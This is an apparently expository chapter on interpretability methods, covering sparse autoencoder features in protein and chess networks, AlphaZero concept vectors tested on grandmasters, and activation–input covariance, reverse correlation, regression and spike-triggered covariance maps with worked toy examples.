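Many reported discoveries are familiar concepts. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance, even if it is easy to understand afterwards. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. They use this distinction to explain why sparse autoencoders perform worse than simpler methods on benchmarks such as AxBench. The benchmark supplies the concept, so a researcher can train a probe for it or ask for it in a prompt. Neither method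 can produce a list of candidate concepts when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

This is a good argument for using autoencoders even if they never find anything beyond human understanding. Their successes are therefore not evidence that they find such things.

Artefacts are hard to recognise because they can have clear names. For example, "number of features present" exactly describes the toy layer's sum component, though the layer contains only A and B. So we can't tell whether a factor is an artefact from how easy it is to describe. Before we read anything into the lack of a name, we have to check for artefacts using the untrained networks, repeated fits and removal tests from the previous section.

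### Protein networks and their labels

If a factor passes those tests, the researcher can compare it with a large catalogue of known concepts. Biologists have some of the largest catalogues. Several groups have compared the features of neural networks trained on proteins with Swiss-Prot, a database that records what parts of each protein do.

*RumiFold* (2026) uses 562 labels for single residues (positions in a protein's chain of amino acids) and 8,714 for whole proteins. In one of its autoencoders, 13.7 per cent of the active features matched a label well enough to receive it, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a particular family of proteins or a region that many proteins share.

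More than 86 per cent of the features have no label, but they don't necessarily represent new biology. The comparison treats a property as absent if Swiss-Prot doesn't list it, so a feature that correctly detects an unrecorded binding site gets a lower score. The researchers also did not remove or amplify any features, so some of the unlabelled ones may have no effect on the network.

The figure is not unusual. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested dictionaries of 20,480 features against 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. Features from a 3-billion-parameter network captured 233 of the concepts, compared with 72 or 95 for an 8-million-parameter network. The best dictionary produced 2,677 good matches between a feature and a concept. Even if each match involved a different feature, about 87 per cent of the features would have no good match.

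How many features lack a name also depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. Protein language models learn only from amino acid sequences, but they encode a good deal about the shapes proteins fold into. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) therefore describes features in geometric terms, which a catalogue of protein functions might not include.

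*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features, all described by GPT-5 agents. The network may still have unnamed features, because a language model can write something about almost any set of examples, and automated descriptions also scored well on transformers with random weights. To be a valid interpretation, a description has to predict when the feature will be active on new inputs.

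### Describing the inputs

Chess makes such predictions easy to check because a program can test a description on millions of positions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They looked at the squares where a feature was most active, proposed a rule and turned it into code. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that match the rule. *Recall* is the share of matching squares on which the feature is active. The table shows five of the features they selected as interpretable.

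| Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| It holds an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| The player's pawn can capture a piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The queens can be exchanged there | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The player's rook or queen there is caught in a skewer | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The network's preferred move starts there | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The description in the first row is as good as possible. In the last row, about 88 per cent of the feature's activations fit the rule, so a researcher who reported only precision would count the feature as explained. But the feature does not activate on more than 98 per cent of the squares that fit the rule. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several features divide a concept between them. If so, this feature responds to some narrower kind of starting square, which still has no name.

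The examples used to test a description should include near misses. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, demonstrate this with Stockfish's moves rather than a network's activations. They gave language models four positions reached after a good move and four reached after a weaker one, and asked for a rule, written as code, that separated the two groups. They then tested the rule on 24 new positions. Eight of these were near misses, in which the player followed the good line for a while before going wrong.

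One rule was that Black had a pawn on d6. It separated the examples but was also true of a near miss, so it couldn't explain why the good move was good. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of position. Rules from direct prompting averaged between 3 and 17 per cent, and the averages rose to between 17 and 30 per cent when the models first built a set of general rules and then chose from it. A description of a factor could easily fail in the same way if the researcher compares the factor's strongest examples only with random inputs.

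Some of the rules also show that a precise description doesn't require a name. One counts only the pieces on the squares between c3 and f6 and requires a lead of two points. The code defines this condition exactly, although chess players have no usual term for it.

### Describing the effect on the output

A researcher may be able to tell what a factor does without knowing what activates it. Lin and colleagues subtract a feature's contribution from the activations and measure how the probability of each move changes. They also measure how later features change, which lets them trace a chain of effects through the network.

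In one position White could give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture on g7. Lin and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, which is that features concerned with defence around the pawn on g2 had too much influence on the choice. This is a useful kind of description, although the example comes from a single position.

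### Concept vectors from AlphaZero's search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) returned to AlphaZero to look for something outside human knowledge. They extracted directions from the network, discarded those that looked familiar or useless, and tested some of the rest on four grandmasters. They call the directions concepts, though nobody had defined them in advance. The study first appeared as a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

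Their method does not factor an activation matrix. It uses AlphaZero's tree search, which produces a preferred line of moves from each position as well as inferior lines. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of an inferior one. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute weights such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

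The direction should therefore score higher throughout the line that AlphaZero prefers. If the plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality reverses. A vector of zeros satisfies all the inequalities as written, so a working version has to require a positive margin.

Suppose in the toy layer the preferred line leads to a position with A, and an inferior line leads to one with neither feature. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is a weight of 0.5 on neuron 1 and 0 on neuron 2. This direction also responds to B. If a second inferior line leads to a position with B, that solution no longer works, and the exact probe for A (weights of 2/3 and −1/3) is now as small as the best solution that uses only neuron 1. Extra inferior lines can rule out some mixtures of features. For this reason, Schut and colleagues added lines that branch off at later moves.

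The labels come from the search, which marks one line as better, rather than from humans. Each layer used has 16,384 neurons, and the lines from one position give far fewer inequalities, so some direction will nearly always satisfy them. Evidence that the direction means something therefore has to come from other positions.

To favour advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They chose the layers by comparing the rank of activations from AlphaZero's games with the rank of activations from human games. Rank is the number of independent directions that the activations span. In the last layer of the network's main stack, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games gave a rank of 8,269, and the same number from human games gave 7,857. The layer that produces move probabilities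 showed a similar gap, 6,771 to 6,544.

Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The evidence is rather weak, because every direction counts equally toward the rank, however little the activations vary along it. Each position can add one to the rank, so in principle 412 unusual positions could account for the whole difference in the main stack.

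### Filtering by teachability and novelty

For each vector, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions, which they call *prototypes*, that satisfied the same inequalities. They then looked for a student that didn't know the concept, meaning an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on less than 20 per cent of the prototypes. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

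They trained the student to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. The student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and 50 passes through a small set of prototypes matched 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, this student also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit may come from prototypes being good training material in general. Testing it on prototypes of a different concept would show how much of what it learned was specific to the original concept.

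To measure novelty, they applied singular value decomposition to the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games separately. This works much like PCA without centring and gives a ranked list of directions for each set of games. They reconstructed every concept vector from the first k directions of each list:

novelty = (squared error with human directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero directions)

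For example, suppose A and B occur in AlphaZero's games as they do in the toy layer, but human games contain only A. The first human direction is then (2, 1) and AlphaZero's is (1, 1). If B's direction has length 1, its squared error is 0.36 using the human direction and 0.10 using AlphaZero's, so its novelty score is 0.26. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent of the vectors, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original set.

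The score measures what is missing from human games, which may not be missing from human knowledge. In the example, B counts as novel even if every player understands it but never reaches such positions. AlphaZero's directions also have an advantage, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. Extracting vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many pass would show how large that advantage is.

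### What four grandmasters learned

The final test was whether people could learn the concepts from examples. The four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no names or explanations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

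| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. (The paper gives the last grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which doesn't account for the missing puzzle.) They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

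Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores with 8 rises, 3 ties, 2 falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles cannot have an ordinary standard error below 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figures. It probably isn't just luck, but the result is modest.

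It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may have primed them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. The study had no control group that studied positions unrelated to the concepts, which could have settled the question, and each grandmaster saw different concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

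One concept shows how hard these directions are to describe. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster played the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king enough for White to make a queen sacrifice a few moves later that would otherwise lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares the advance of a pawn in front of White's own king.

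Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often while improving piece placement. Many good plans would fit that description, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also linked the vector to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which are concepts that people had already labelled. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

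The AlphaZero study argues that any description in words will make a new concept sound like an old one, because existing words refer to old ideas. This may be right, but it makes the claim of novelty difficult to refute. The study gives reasonable evidence that strong players can learn something from examples of AlphaZero's lines, but much weaker evidence that each vector represents one new idea.

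### Whether a network's parts must make sense to people

All of this assumes that an unnamed factor stands for something a person could understand with enough effort. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions that assumption. It distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent many features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features that way. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. A complete list of features would fully describe the network only if both the strong claim and this additional assumption were true.

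The further assumption could fail for a loop counter. A program that repeats a step needs a variable to keep track of the repetitions, and a network could represent such a variable as a direction. The direction would be a real part of the computation but would correspond to nothing in the input or output, so a researcher could not work out what it represents by studying the inputs on which it scores highest.

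The essay's argument against the strong claim draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can behave as though it knows something without storing that knowledge anywhere in particular. For example, AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search found that the move led to better results, but there may be no layer whose activations contain the reasons for that preference. If so, no decomposition of the activations will find those reasons, however large the dictionary.

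The best reply is that discovering features doesn't require the strong claim. Even according to the essay, there is good evidence for the weak claim, and researchers can use it to show that a network represents some particular thing. They can't infer that something is absent from the network just because it is missing from their list. This is a serious problem for proposals to make AI systems safe by listing all their features and checking each one, but not for someone who wants to learn a new idea from a chess program.

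The chess example, which the essay credits to a talk by Lisa Schut, also allows a partial answer. Schut's method looks for directions that separate the lines the search selects from those it rejects. If such a direction also separates them in new positions, the network's activations contain at least some of the information behind the search's choice.

The strong claim is still hard to test. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that if the claim were true, large enough autoencoders should converge on one set of features, and knows of no evidence that they do. Autoencoders trained from different seeds find different features, which fits that doubt, though the training method could equally be the cause. One commenter points out that existing techniques can't distinguish a network whose features aren't directions from one whose directions people can't understand. For something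 like a loop counter, the more promising approach is to measure which earlier features change it and which later ones it changes, as Lin and colleagues did in Leela Chess Zero.

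## Measuring how one neuron covaries with the input

Activation–input covariance is the other method that needs no list of concepts. It analyzes one neuron at a time and produces a map with the same shape as the input. The arithmetic is simpler than in any factoring method, but the maps are easy to misread.

### The calculation

1. Choose a neuron and a dataset of inputs.
2. Run every input through the network and record the neuron's activation, z, along with the value of every input feature, xⱼ.
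3. For each input feature, compute its covariance with the activation, cov(z, xⱼ).
4. Arrange the covariances in the layout of the input, such as an image or a chessboard, and draw larger values darker.

In the toy layer, A and B can serve as the input features. Neuron 1's average product with A is 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.21. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.3 × 0.1, gives a covariance of 0.18. The same calculation for B gives 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. Neuron 1 computes 2A + B, so here the covariances have the same 2:1 ratio as the weights.

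When an input feature is either present or absent, the covariance has a simple form. If the feature is present with probability p, then

cov(z, x) = p(1 − p) × (average activation with the feature − average activation without it)

For A, the covariance is 0.09 × (2.1 − 0.1) = 0.18. The factor p(1 − p) makes common input features look more important. Suppose one piece stands on its square in half of all positions and another in 1 per cent of them, and each raises the neuron's average activation by the same amount. The common piece then has a covariance about 25 times as large. Dividing each covariance by p(1 − p) leaves the difference in averages, which allows a fairer comparison between rare and common pieces, but the estimates for rare pieces are noisier because few positions contain them.

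Covariances are almost never exactly zero in a finite sample, so the researcher also needs to know how large they get by chance. To estimate this, the researcher can shuffle the neuron's activations among the inputs and recalculate the map. As with parallel analysis, the shuffling should move the activations from each game or document as a block, to respect how the data were collected.

### Single neurons in AlphaZero

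McGrath and colleagues applied this method to every neuron in the fully trained AlphaZero network, using 1.4 million random positions from grandmaster games. The input has 7,616 features (119 planes of 64 squares) and each block has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 125 million covariances per block.

Many interpretability methods use gradients instead, which measure how much an activation would change if an input changed slightly. McGrath and colleagues avoided gradients because nearly all of AlphaZero's inputs are either 0 or 1. Changing one of these slightly produces a value the network has never received, such as 0.1 for a knight on f3, so the network's response may have little to do with how it responds to real positions.

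The covariances must lie between −3.75 and 3.75, because activations lie between 0 and 15 and the factor p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The paper gives a wider range of −15 to 15, based on these activation limits and inputs between 0 and 1.

To draw a neuron's map, they took the twelve planes that show the current positions of the pieces, set negative covariances to zero and scaled the rest so that the largest was 1. They then drew all twelve planes on one board, making each piece more opaque the higher its covariance. The player to move always appears as White.

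This makes the maps easy to read but removes some information. An empty square may mean that a piece there makes no difference or that it lowers the activation. Because of the scaling, the map for a neuron that hardly covaries with anything can look as vivid as the map for one with strong covariances. The maps also leave out the seven earlier positions, castling rights and move counters.

The published examples are all neurons at the grid position for e4. For the first block, McGrath and colleagues show channels 1 to 15, an arbitrary choice, so the maps were not selected for their appearance. Most of the strong covariances are with pieces on or next to e4. Channel 6, for instance, responds to a particular row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with the two rows of squares in front of them empty. Channel 10 responds to opposing pawns in the centre, and channel 8 to an opposing light-squared bishop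 there.

They also looked for neurons that respond to a type of move, and show the first five they found:

| Channel at e4 | Pieces in the map | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 90 | bishop and queen on the same square | a piece on f3 or e4 can move far along a diagonal |
| 33 and 92 | rook and queen on the same square | an opposing piece on e5 can move far along a rank or file |
| 91 | bishop or queen on d5, rook or queen on e3 | both kinds of mover, on different squares |

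A bishop and a queen can't share a square, so a map that shows both on f3 must combine different positions. The neuron probably responds to what the two pieces have in common. Channel 15 responds only to the bishop.

McGrath and colleagues leave open how maps of single neurons relate to concepts that the layer encodes across many neurons. Part of the answer is that the map of any direction is the weighted sum of its neurons' maps, because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. In the toy layer, the probe for A gives neuron 1 a weight of 2/3 and neuron 2 a weight of −1/3. Neuron 1's covariances with A and B are 0.18 and 0.09, and neuron 2's are 0.09 and 0.18. Their weighted sum is 0.09 for A and 0 for B, so the direction's map shows only A, although each neuron's map shows both. McGrath and colleagues also pose the harder problem of explaining a concept's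 value in one particular position.

### The same neuron in successive blocks

McGrath and colleagues followed two of these neurons through all 20 blocks. The map for channel 10 hardly changed. It shows opposing central pawns from the first block to the last, which suggests that the network keeps this information available. Piece positions are useful at every stage because the network has to assign probabilities to legal moves at the end.

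Channel 8 changed a great deal. It covaried most with the opposing bishop in the centre at first, later with an opposing pawn on e4, and finally with a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

It makes sense to compare channel 10 in one block with channel 10 in the next only because AlphaZero is a residual network. If zˡ is a neuron's activation after block l, and g is what the block's convolutions add to it, then

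zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + g)

Since zˡ⁻¹ is never negative, the ReLU has no effect unless g is negative and larger in size than zˡ⁻¹. Leaving aside those cases and the cap at 15, the covariances simply add:

cov(zˡ, x) = cov(zˡ⁻¹, x) + cov(g, x)

A block that adds little to a neuron therefore leaves that neuron's map nearly unchanged. In a network without these skip connections, each layer's channel numbering is arbitrary. Swapping channels 10 and 11 in one layer, along with the weights applied to them in the next, would not change what the network computes. In AlphaZero, the same swap would preserve the computation only if it were made in every block at once.

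Small additions can change what a neuron covaries with most. Suppose two further blocks each add B to neuron 1 of the toy layer. Its covariance with A stays at 0.18, while its covariance with B rises from 0.09 to 0.18 after the first block and to 0.27 after the second. The neuron now covaries more with B than with A.

Two neurons are too few to show how common either behaviour is. Correlating every neuron's map with its map in the next block would be an easy way to find out. A stable map also doesn't prove that later blocks use the information, since they may just never remove it.

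### Reverse correlation in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long used almost the same calculation on living neurons, under the name *reverse correlation*. They show an animal a random, flickering stimulus, record when a neuron fires a spike (a brief electrical pulse), and average the stimuli that came just before the spikes. Subtracting the average of all the stimuli gives the *spike-triggered average*:

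STA = E[s | spike] − E[s]

If y is 1 when the neuron spikes and 0 when it doesn't, the covariance of y with the stimulus is the spike-triggered average multiplied by the probability of a spike. An artificial neuron has activations instead of spikes, so the average weights each input by the activation it causes. The spike-triggered average is then the activation–input covariance divided by the mean activation, so the two differ only in scale. For neuron 1 of the toy layer, the average is 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6 for A and 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.3 for B.

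The important difference is that McGrath and colleagues used real games as inputs, whereas neuroscientists often use white noise, in which every pixel or time point varies independently. *What causes a neuron to spike?* explains that they do this because white noise contains every possible signal, so the experimenter has to assume very little about what the neuron responds to.

Gaussian white noise also guarantees that the spike-triggered average is proportional to the neuron's weights, as long as the neuron's response depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs and rises with that sum (Dehghani, 2026, *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*). The exact shape of the response doesn't matter, so the result holds for a ReLU. There is no such guarantee for real chess positions, where the inputs are neither Gaussian nor independent.

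In a living neuron, a spike changes the chance of another spike soon afterwards, so the average reflects the neuron's recent activity as well as the stimulus. This problem doesn't arise in AlphaZero's network, where an activation depends only on the current input.

When a neuron's response depends on context, neuroscientists can calculate a separate spike-triggered average for each context. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) does this for H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly's visual system, to describe its response at each level of contrast. The same could be done for a chess network by making one map from openings and another from endgames.

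### White noise and artificial networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied these methods to image classifiers. They gave a million white-noise images to a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy, then averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit. Each result is a spike-triggered average in which the "spike" is the network's choice of that digit.

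The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise by eye, but the network classified most of the noise as 8, and it classified the average image for 8 as a 2. Borji and Lin also tested how much information the averages contain by assigning real digits to whichever average they matched best. This classified 25.8 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance and 63.1 per cent using averages of the training images instead. The noise averages evidently capture only a small part of what the network does.

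How recognisable the averages look is also a poor guide to how good they are. The averages from a logistic regression classifier did not look like digits at all, but they classified 47.6 per cent of the real digits correctly.

Borji and Lin recorded single neurons' responses to a million random patterns and recovered filters such as oriented edges. They report that the recovered filters were exactly the same as the trained weights. The theory predicts this match, up to scale, for the first layer, because its neurons compute weighted sums of pixels. The match can't hold literally in deeper layers, where neurons have no weights on the pixels. In one network, they had to replace the ReLU with a smooth function because some ReLU neurons never responded to the random patterns.

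The lack of response was much worse in networks that classify photographs. Borji and Lin gave several ImageNet classifiers a million noise images with some of the structure of photographs. ResNet152 assigned no images to 564 of the 1,000 categories, and two smaller networks put every image in a single category. The noise images were much smaller than those the networks were trained on, which may explain part of this. But in general, if a neuron responds to a complicated object, random noise may never contain anything like it.

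More structured noise can help. For the digits, Borji and Lin built images from wavelets (small striped patches) combined roughly as they are in real digits, which raised the accuracy of the averages from 25.8 to 35.5 per cent. About 100 images from a briefly trained generative network were enough to produce recognisable averages. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) uses no noise and instead maps the area that each artificial neuron responds to by showing it short bars at the angle that it responds to most strongly.

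White noise would be an unsuitable input for AlphaZero because randomly placed pieces rarely form a legal position. Positions from real games are legal, but their input features are correlated.

Unlike real data, random inputs can reveal responses nobody expected. Borji and Lin put a small x-shaped mark in the top left corner of half the training images of 0 and relabelled those images as 1. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but misclassified every marked 0. The noise averages had a strong spot in the same corner, although the researchers used no marked images to compute them. A map made from clean digits could not have shown this, because the corner of a clean image is always blank.

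### Inputs that occur together

Suppose the toy layer's input contains a third feature, C, which neither neuron uses. C is present in 55 per cent of the observations that contain A and 5 per cent of those that don't, and it is independent of B. Like A and B, C is present in a tenth of observations overall. Its covariance with A is 0.055 − 0.01 = 0.045. Neuron 1 computes 2A + B, so its covariance with C is 2 × 0.045 = 0.09.

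Neuron 1's covariance with C exactly equals its covariance with B. The map therefore shades B and C equally dark, although B affects the neuron and C doesn't. More data won't remove the covariance with C, because C really is more likely to be present when neuron 1 is active.

AlphaZero provides a clear example of this. The map of channel 6 in the first block also shows rooks on a1 and a8. McGrath and colleagues explain that the arrangement of pieces the neuron responds to occurs mostly in certain openings, when the rooks are usually still in their corners. The architecture supports this explanation, because information from the piece planes travels at most three squares by the end of the first block and so cannot reach e4 from the a-file, four squares away. The neuron could still respond to castling rights, which the network receives at every square, but those are a different input feature.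 In later blocks, information has crossed the board, so the architecture can no longer rule out a direct response to distant pieces.

Linear regression separates the inputs. It looks for weights that predict the activation from all the input features together, so C gets credit only for what A and B can't explain. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the input features and c is the list of their covariances with the neuron, the regression weights are

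w = Σ⁻¹c

For A, B and C, the covariances are as follows.

| Input feature | Covariance with A | with B | with C | with neuron 1 | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.18 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| C | 0.045 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

We can check the weights by computing the covariance with C that they imply, which is 2 × 0.045 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.09 = 0.09. Neuroscientists make the same correction when their stimuli are correlated. Borji and Lin call the result the *whitened* spike-triggered average and note that it is equivalent to least-squares regression.

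Regression estimates weights less precisely when inputs are strongly correlated. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their estimated weights is a third larger than if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it is 50 times as large. AlphaZero's input contains eight successive positions, and one move changes only a few squares, so many of the inputs are nearly duplicates.

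Some relationships between inputs are exact. Each side always has one king, so the 64 entries of a king plane add up to 1, and any one of them can be calculated from the other 63. The matrix Σ then has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. Adding a penalty on large weights produces a single answer, but the penalty then determines how credit is divided among inputs whose effects can't be separated using the data.

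The most direct check is to change the input. A researcher can delete the rook on a1 in a few thousand positions, run the network again and see whether the neuron's activation changes. This is much easier than changing a factor inside the network, because the input already represents each piece on each square as a separate number. The altered positions should still be plausible, which rules out deleting a king.

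### Patterns and weights

Brain-imaging researchers have argued that covariances can give a better map than regression weights. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned their field against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain carries a signal.

In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, s + d, and a second channel records only the disturbance, d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Someone who read those weights as a map of the signal would conclude that both channels carry it equally strongly, when the second doesn't carry it at all.

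A classifier can even give an uninformative channel more weight than an informative one. In another of their examples, the averages of two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone 0.04. The best classifier reaches 0.92, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because it uses channel 2 to cancel the noise in channel 1.

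Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter*, since they describe how to extract the signal. They call the strength with which the signal appears in each channel a *pattern*. For a single extracted signal, the pattern is proportional to

Σw = cov(x, w·x)

where x is the vector of measurements. This is the covariance of each channel with the classifier's output. In the second example, the weights of 1 and 2 turn into covariances of 2.67 and 0, which correctly places the class information in channel 1. Brain-imaging researchers still use the conversion, for instance in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, which applies it to classifiers trained on the connections between brain regions.

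An activation–input covariance map is therefore a pattern, with the neuron's activation as the extracted signal. Patterns and filters match when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, as A and B do in the toy layer.

When covariances and weights disagree, which to use depends on the question. Covariances show what is usually in the input when the neuron is active, while weights show how the neuron's activation depends on each input when the others stay the same. Haufe and colleagues preferred patterns because they wanted to locate signals in the brain, and they point out that a surgeon who relied on weights might remove the wrong tissue. Interpretability researchers usually want to know what the neuron computes, and weights are better for that.

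A covariance map can include an input that the neuron ignores, like C, and the heartbeat example shows that it can also leave out an input that the neuron uses. Suppose a neuron computes the first channel minus the second, and s and d are independent with a variance of 1. The neuron's covariance is then 1 with the first channel and 0 with the second, so the map is blank at the second channel even though the neuron depends equally on both.

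Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. But normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it also uses age.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include a suppressor. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, count it as a false positive, because they want explanations to highlight only inputs with a statistical relation to the target. Age has no such relation to the disease, but changing the patient's age would change the model's prediction, so a description of the model that omitted age would be incomplete. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that, in a simple model,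 the covariance pattern gives the suppressor no importance, while methods that alter the inputs and measure the effect give it some.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extends patterns to deep networks with PatternNet, which computes a pattern for every neuron from the covariance between the neuron's output and its immediate inputs, the activations of the layer below. For ReLU neurons, it uses separate patterns for positive and negative weighted sums. The positive pattern includes only the cases in which the neuron is active (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019). PatternNet then traces a signal from the output back to the input, using the patterns in place of the weights (*Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, 2019). Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet has shown weaknesses on tests where suppressors act nonlinearly.

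### Symmetric responses

A neuron's output can depend entirely on an input even though its map shows zero covariance with that input. For example, if x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and the neuron outputs x², the covariance is zero because x is distributed symmetrically around 0, as in the first section's example with −1, 0 and 1. Some neurons in the visual system behave roughly like this, responding equally to a striped pattern and to the same pattern with light and dark reversed.

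The average input is the same whether or not the neuron is active, but the spread differs because large activations occur only when x is far from zero. *Spike-triggered covariance* detects this difference in three steps.

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the inputs, weighting each input by the activation it causes.
2. Subtract the ordinary covariance matrix of the inputs.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the difference whose eigenvalues are clearly different from zero.

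For the neuron that outputs x², the weighted variance is E[x⁴] / E[x²] = 3. Subtracting the ordinary variance leaves 2. The difference would be 0 for an input that doesn't affect the neuron's output.

When a neuron has several inputs, the eigenvectors of the difference matrix give the input direction it responds to. For example, a neuron with two independent Gaussian inputs might output (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)². Its difference matrix has 0.72 and 1.28 on the diagonal and 0.96 off it. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by this matrix gives (1.2, 1.6), so (0.6, 0.8) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The other eigenvalue is 0. The method recovers the neuron's weights except for their overall sign, which has no effect on the output. A negative eigenvalue would mean that the input varies less than usual along its eigenvector when the neuron is active, so large values in that direction suppress the neuron.

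Dehghani demonstrates both methods on 120,000 samples of simulated Gaussian noise. The table shows the correlation between the true weights and the recovered ones, ignoring sign.

| Simulated neuron | Spike-triggered average | Spike-triggered covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a weighted sum | 0.990 | – |
| Responds to the square of the sum | 0.061 | 0.989 |

A researcher who used only the average would conclude that the second neuron doesn't respond to anything in particular.

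*Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applies spike-triggered covariance to an artificial network modelled on the visual cortex, using 500,000 random colour images of 10 × 10 pixels. Each of the four neurons shown had several directions that excited it and others that suppressed it, so no single map could have described it.

The matrix grows with the square of the number of inputs. For each neuron, it would have about 295,000 distinct entries for AlphaZero's 768 piece inputs and 29 million for all 7,616 inputs. Correlations between inputs also distort the result, as they do for ordinary covariance maps, and recovering the weights cleanly requires Gaussian noise.

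### Combinations of pieces

Each piece in AlphaZero's input is either present or absent, so a neuron can't respond symmetrically to a single piece, but the equivalent problem arises with combinations of pieces. The table shows three neurons that output 1 under different conditions on A and B. As before, A and B are each present with probability 0.1. The last column gives the weights from a regression that also includes the product A × B, which is 1 only when both are present.

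| The neuron is active when | Covariance with A | Covariance with B | Weights on A, B and A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both are present | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0, 0 and 1 |
| at least one is present | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1, 1 and −1 |
| exactly one is present | 0.072 | 0.072 | 1, 1 and −2 |

The three maps are identical once each is scaled so that its largest covariance is 1. If A and B were each present half the time, the third neuron would have zero covariance with both, so its map would be blank.

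The ReLU produces neurons like the one in the first row. For example, ReLU(2A + B − 2) is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Its weights on A and B are 2 and 1, but its covariances with them are equal. With Gaussian white noise as input, the theory guarantees that the covariances would be in the ratio of 2 to 1.

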